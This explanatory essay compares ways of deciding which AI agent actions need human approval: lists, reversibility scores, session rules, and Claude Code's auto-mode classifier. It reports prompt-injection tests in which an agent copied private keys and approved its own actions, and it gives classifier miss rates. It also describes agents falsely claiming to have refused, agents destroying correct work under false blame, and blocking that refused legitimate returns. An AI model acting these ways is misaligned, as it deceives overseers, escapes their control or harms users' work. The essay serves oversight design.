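With a list, people decide in advance which kinds of action need approval, and software checks each action against the list. IMDA's framework favours this approach, advising companies to set checkpoints for human approval before high-stakes and irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves unusually. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them, but it mostly leaves open which actions should wait for approval. In the one case it does specify, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two people have separately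 confirmed it, though there are some exceptions.

A list works well when you can tell from an action's name what it will do. The subscription company has one tool for charging cards and another for sending email, so a list of four tools would cover its four irreversible steps. A list works less well in a web browser, where one click may open a menu and the next may place an order. For this reason, Magentic-UI uses a language model to decide which clicks reach a person, so a model decides many of the hard cases even in a system built around a list.

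A company could also build its list from the hints that tool developers supply, but that would change which tools need approval. If approval is required for any action whose effects can't be exactly undone, using the hints that Waghmare and Sufi checked instead of their draft labels would remove the requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41 others.

Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI for about an hour on jobs such as ordering a pizza. Six of them thought the system didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. Participants did want to approve payments, and some mentioned emails and subscriptions. Two wanted more requests than necessary so that they wouldn't miss anything important. Four asked for a third answer besides yes and no, which would help an employee who wants to approve a list of charges after correcting one of them. These are opinions from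 a short session, and the study didn't measure whether the approvals prevented mistakes.

The team also tried 24 attacks on the system, such as web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None worked with the default settings. But the agent also ran in an isolated environment, with a browser that held none of the user's logins, so the result doesn't show how much the approvals contributed. When they switched the protections off, they got the agent to copy private keys. They also got it to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. A company should therefore keep the approval screen, like the payment credentials, out of the agent's reach. The tests date from April and May 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

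### Scoring how well an action can be undone

POLAR replaces the yes-or-no list with a score. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance how someone could undo the change. The software then gives each undo step a score between 0 and 1:

| How the undo works | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse exists | *w* |
| Someone can undo it only under a certain condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
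| Someone can compensate for it | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the author's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a number below 1 that stands for what compensation leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. A series of undo steps gets the score of its weakest step:

score = min(score of each step)

Suppose the agent moves a subscriber to a new plan and charges her card. Moving her back scores 1. If the author is 95% confident in the refund and estimates the loss at 0.1, the refund scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the whole series gets the same score. The version that Kang and colleagues tested blocks anything below 0.80, so both actions can run. If the agent also emails the subscriber, the score falls to 0 and POLAR blocks the call.

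Tests of POLAR used six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, business and safety method. The average task reward, a measure of how well the agents did their jobs, rose in eight of the 18 pairings of model and business. Four of the six models did better at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two that had done best there without POLAR got worse, by 0.07 and 0.12. At the shop, five of the six got worse, one by 0.24.

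In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which probably explains the results there. A return may be hard to reverse and still be exactly what the customer asked for. A low score is a reason to ask someone, but the tested version refused outright. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks for confirmation, but withheld its results because their surviving records conflicted.

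The gains at the airline may not come from the scoring either. When the researchers removed most of the undo rules for one model, POLAR blocked nearly every change, and the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better when it can change less. The reward measures completed tasks, so nobody knows how many of the blocked actions would have caused harm.

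### Keeping track of what the agent has read

A sorter that looks at one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore includes a session rule. Once the agent has read any data, every later action that could send data out of the company counts as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, which looks like reading, because the address the agent requests can carry data to whoever runs the site. An agent that had read the customer records would need approval to open a page that isn't on the list.

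To test the rule, Waghmare and Sufi worked out where different sorters would have stopped to ask a person in 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on simulated tasks. Of these runs, 949 contained an attacker's instructions and 1,209 were harmless. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

| When the software asks | Harmful actions it would have caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
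|---|---|---|
| Only at high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| At every action that writes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| By recovery class, with the session rule | 29 | 1,904 |

The session rule caught 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule and needed only nine more approval requests. But sorting actions by reversibility did not leave people with less to approve. Both rules produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent did its job would have finished without a request under the session rule. Saving a copy before certain file edits, so that they could run without review, removed just one request from the harmless runs.

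Asking a person only about high-severity actions cut the requests by 43%, but it missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions. Reducing requests seems to mean missing more harmful actions, at least in jobs like these. The subscription company does better because nearly all of its agent's steps are reading, drafting and editing a copy. An agent that changes customers' bookings all day has fewer harmless steps that it can take without asking.

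All 11 extra catches came from treating web pages as a way data could be sent out. When the researchers counted opening a page as ordinary reading, the rule caught 18, the same as the read/write rule. The perfect score also excludes another 18 successful attacks that they couldn't link to a single action. Because these were recordings, no person answered the requests, and an employee might well have approved the harmful ones.

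### A model that judges each request

Claude Code's auto mode puts a second model in the reviewer's place. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends rules known to be broad enough to let any code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them in the version history.
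3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

The first two tiers are a fixed list, so the model judges only what the list leaves open.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured both on its own employees' work and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

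| | Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | Invented leaks missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also lets through about another tenth of the overreaching actions.

A company could send the flagged actions to a person instead of a second stage. The first stage flags 93.4% of the overreaching actions, and 83% are still blocked after the second, so the second stage keeps about 89% of what it should:

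83 / 93.4 ≈ 0.89

To do better, the employee would have to refuse at least 89% of the dangerous requests while also reviewing hundreds of harmless ones, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6%.

The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. They therefore exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

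### Why the classifier misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The user had never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as permission for the new action.

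The subscription company could easily run into this problem, because "Sort out the old records" might mean deleting them, archiving them or correcting the addresses. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm. A fixed list avoids the problem for deletions, because the software asks for approval before deleting records, whatever the user said earlier.

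Anthropic also lets the classifier read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations and tool results because the agent could argue that a deletion was safe, or a web page could contain planted instructions. The classifier did worse on the overreaching actions when Anthropic included this material. But if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never gave a number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

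When the classifier blocks something, the request usually doesn't go to a person. Claude gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. Only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, does a person take over. This keeps false alarms cheap, since most cost one retry. It also gives a persistent agent more than one try. If Claude attempted three versions of the same forbidden action, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is

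1 − 0.83^3 ≈ 43%

The tries are unlikely to be independent, and Claude may well give up after the first, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But for an action such as deleting the only copy of the records, the first blocked try should go straight to a person.

### The agent's own judgement

The agent could also decide when to ask a person. That needs no extra software, and the agent has more information about the job than any separate system for sorting its actions. But agents don't reliably hold back when they should, and the AgentAbstain study found that some acted first and then claimed to have refused. A company should therefore check the log of tool calls instead of asking the agent what it did.

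*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames them for a fault. In each of 365 tasks, the agent started with correct work, either its own or inherited from an earlier session, and then received a false accusation. The agent couldn't access the outside system containing the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

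An agent may go ahead with a harmful action even when it can describe the danger accurately. In one task, a manager blamed a fault on a website's certificate setting, which was correct and needed for secure connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed, then removed the setting and cut off the secure site.

The researchers measured the damage by running a fixed set of later events on what the agent left behind, such as 60 secure connections to the website, and counting how many failed. Across 14 models in Claude Code, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs. The rate also varied with the surrounding software. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, another coding agent. A company that has tested a model's judgement in one program can't assume the result will hold in another.

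Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on two of the models in four agent programs:

| Remedy | Runs with damage | Average share of later events that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| A written rule to show new evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| A gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent seems to have accepted false blame or ignored evidence | 10.8% | 8.9% |

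The gate on irreversible actions cut the share of damaged runs by 72%. It opened if a user confirmed the action a second time or if the agent cited new evidence that someone could check, so it wasn't purely a human refusal point. The pooled results don't show how much each condition contributed, which makes them better evidence for stopping before irreversible actions than for having a person do the stopping.

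The written rule did nearly as well, which is surprising because an agent can easily ignore its instructions. A rule takes almost no effort to add, so a company might as well include one. But agents still damaged correct work in about one run in eight, which is far too often if that work is the only copy of the customer records.

Every accusation in the experiment was false, so a gate that blocked all corrections would have scored perfectly. A real company also gets true complaints, and the study doesn't show how often these gates would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

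### Should a classifier replace the person?

Anthropic mostly favors letting auto mode decide which actions reach a person. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. As evidence from real use, it cites a lower rate of serious unintended harm in flagged sessions (2.4% with auto mode, against 6.3% with manual approval).

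Those percentages depend on how many sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged in each mode, which the company doesn't report. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm that the systems flagged:

| | Sessions | Flagged | Flagged with serious harm | Share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 10,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |
| Auto mode | 10,000 | 2,625 | 63 | 2.4% |

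In this case, the two modes would be equally harmful, and auto mode would look better only because more of its harmless sessions were flagged. That could happen if the systems flagged sessions for dangerous attempts that the classifier had already blocked. But if auto-mode sessions are longer, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage per action, because each session contains more actions that could go wrong.

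The comparison has other limits. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the users who chose it may have differed from the rest in experience and in their work. The model that graded the harm could also have missed some of the same harms as the model that approved the actions. Assigning users to the two modes at random and counting harm in all sessions would resolve much of this uncertainty.

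Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It says auto mode makes its models more practical for jobs that run for hours, and that business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes. It did hire outside testers. Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's fixes. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions, and none succeeded against the three models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with no permission checks, so the test shows little about the classifier.

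Anthropic's concessions are more persuasive because they go against its own interest. It published the 17% miss rate and still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

This advice also shows how narrow the dispute is. Anthropic compared its classifier with people who face a prompt for every command. That comparison supports replacing uniform review, but none of these studies has compared a classifier with a person who receives four requests, each with the full list of charges and a clear statement of what she can't undo.

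### A list for the few steps, a model for the many

The gate formula can help decide how to divide the work between a classifier and a person. In the subscription company's job, the company could send the employee every step of a given kind or only the steps a classifier flags. Assume the same error rate and losses as before, and the careful $10 review. If the classifier costs nothing to run and, like auto mode's, flags 83% of the wrong steps and 0.4% of the right ones, the employee reviews only about 1.2% of the steps.

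| Steps | Value if she reviews all of them | Value if she reviews only flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| The four irreversible steps | $360 | $331 |
| The 96 ordinary steps | −$941 | $4 |

At the irreversible steps, the classifier saves the reviewer nearly $40 of time, but the mistakes it misses cost the company more than that. At the ordinary steps, it turns a large loss into a tiny gain. So a fixed list should send every irreversible step to her, and the classifier can select which of the other steps she reviews.

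The size of the difference depends on numbers measured in other settings. Anthropic tested its classifier on coding, and it might do better or worse on card charges. The calculation also assumes that the employee is as likely to catch a mistake the classifier flags as any other. If the flagged mistakes are mostly obvious ones, she would catch more than half of them, and the classifier would look better. But she might trust the classifier too much and approve whatever it flags with a mild warning.

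If the list requires approval for a deletion, neither the classifier nor the agent should be able to waive it, however confident they are that the user has agreed, but both should be able to request approval for other actions. An agent that notices something odd about a routine correction can stop and ask, and a classifier can hold back a harmless-looking script that would email every customer. These extra requests take up the employee's attention, so the company should count them and investigate any tool that produces a lot of them.

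Somebody also has to check the sorter, because the employee can't report a mistake she never sees. The company can plant harmful actions in a test copy of the workflow and count how many reach her screen. It can also have someone inspect a small random sample of the actions that ran unreviewed, then use what the sorter missed to add to the list.
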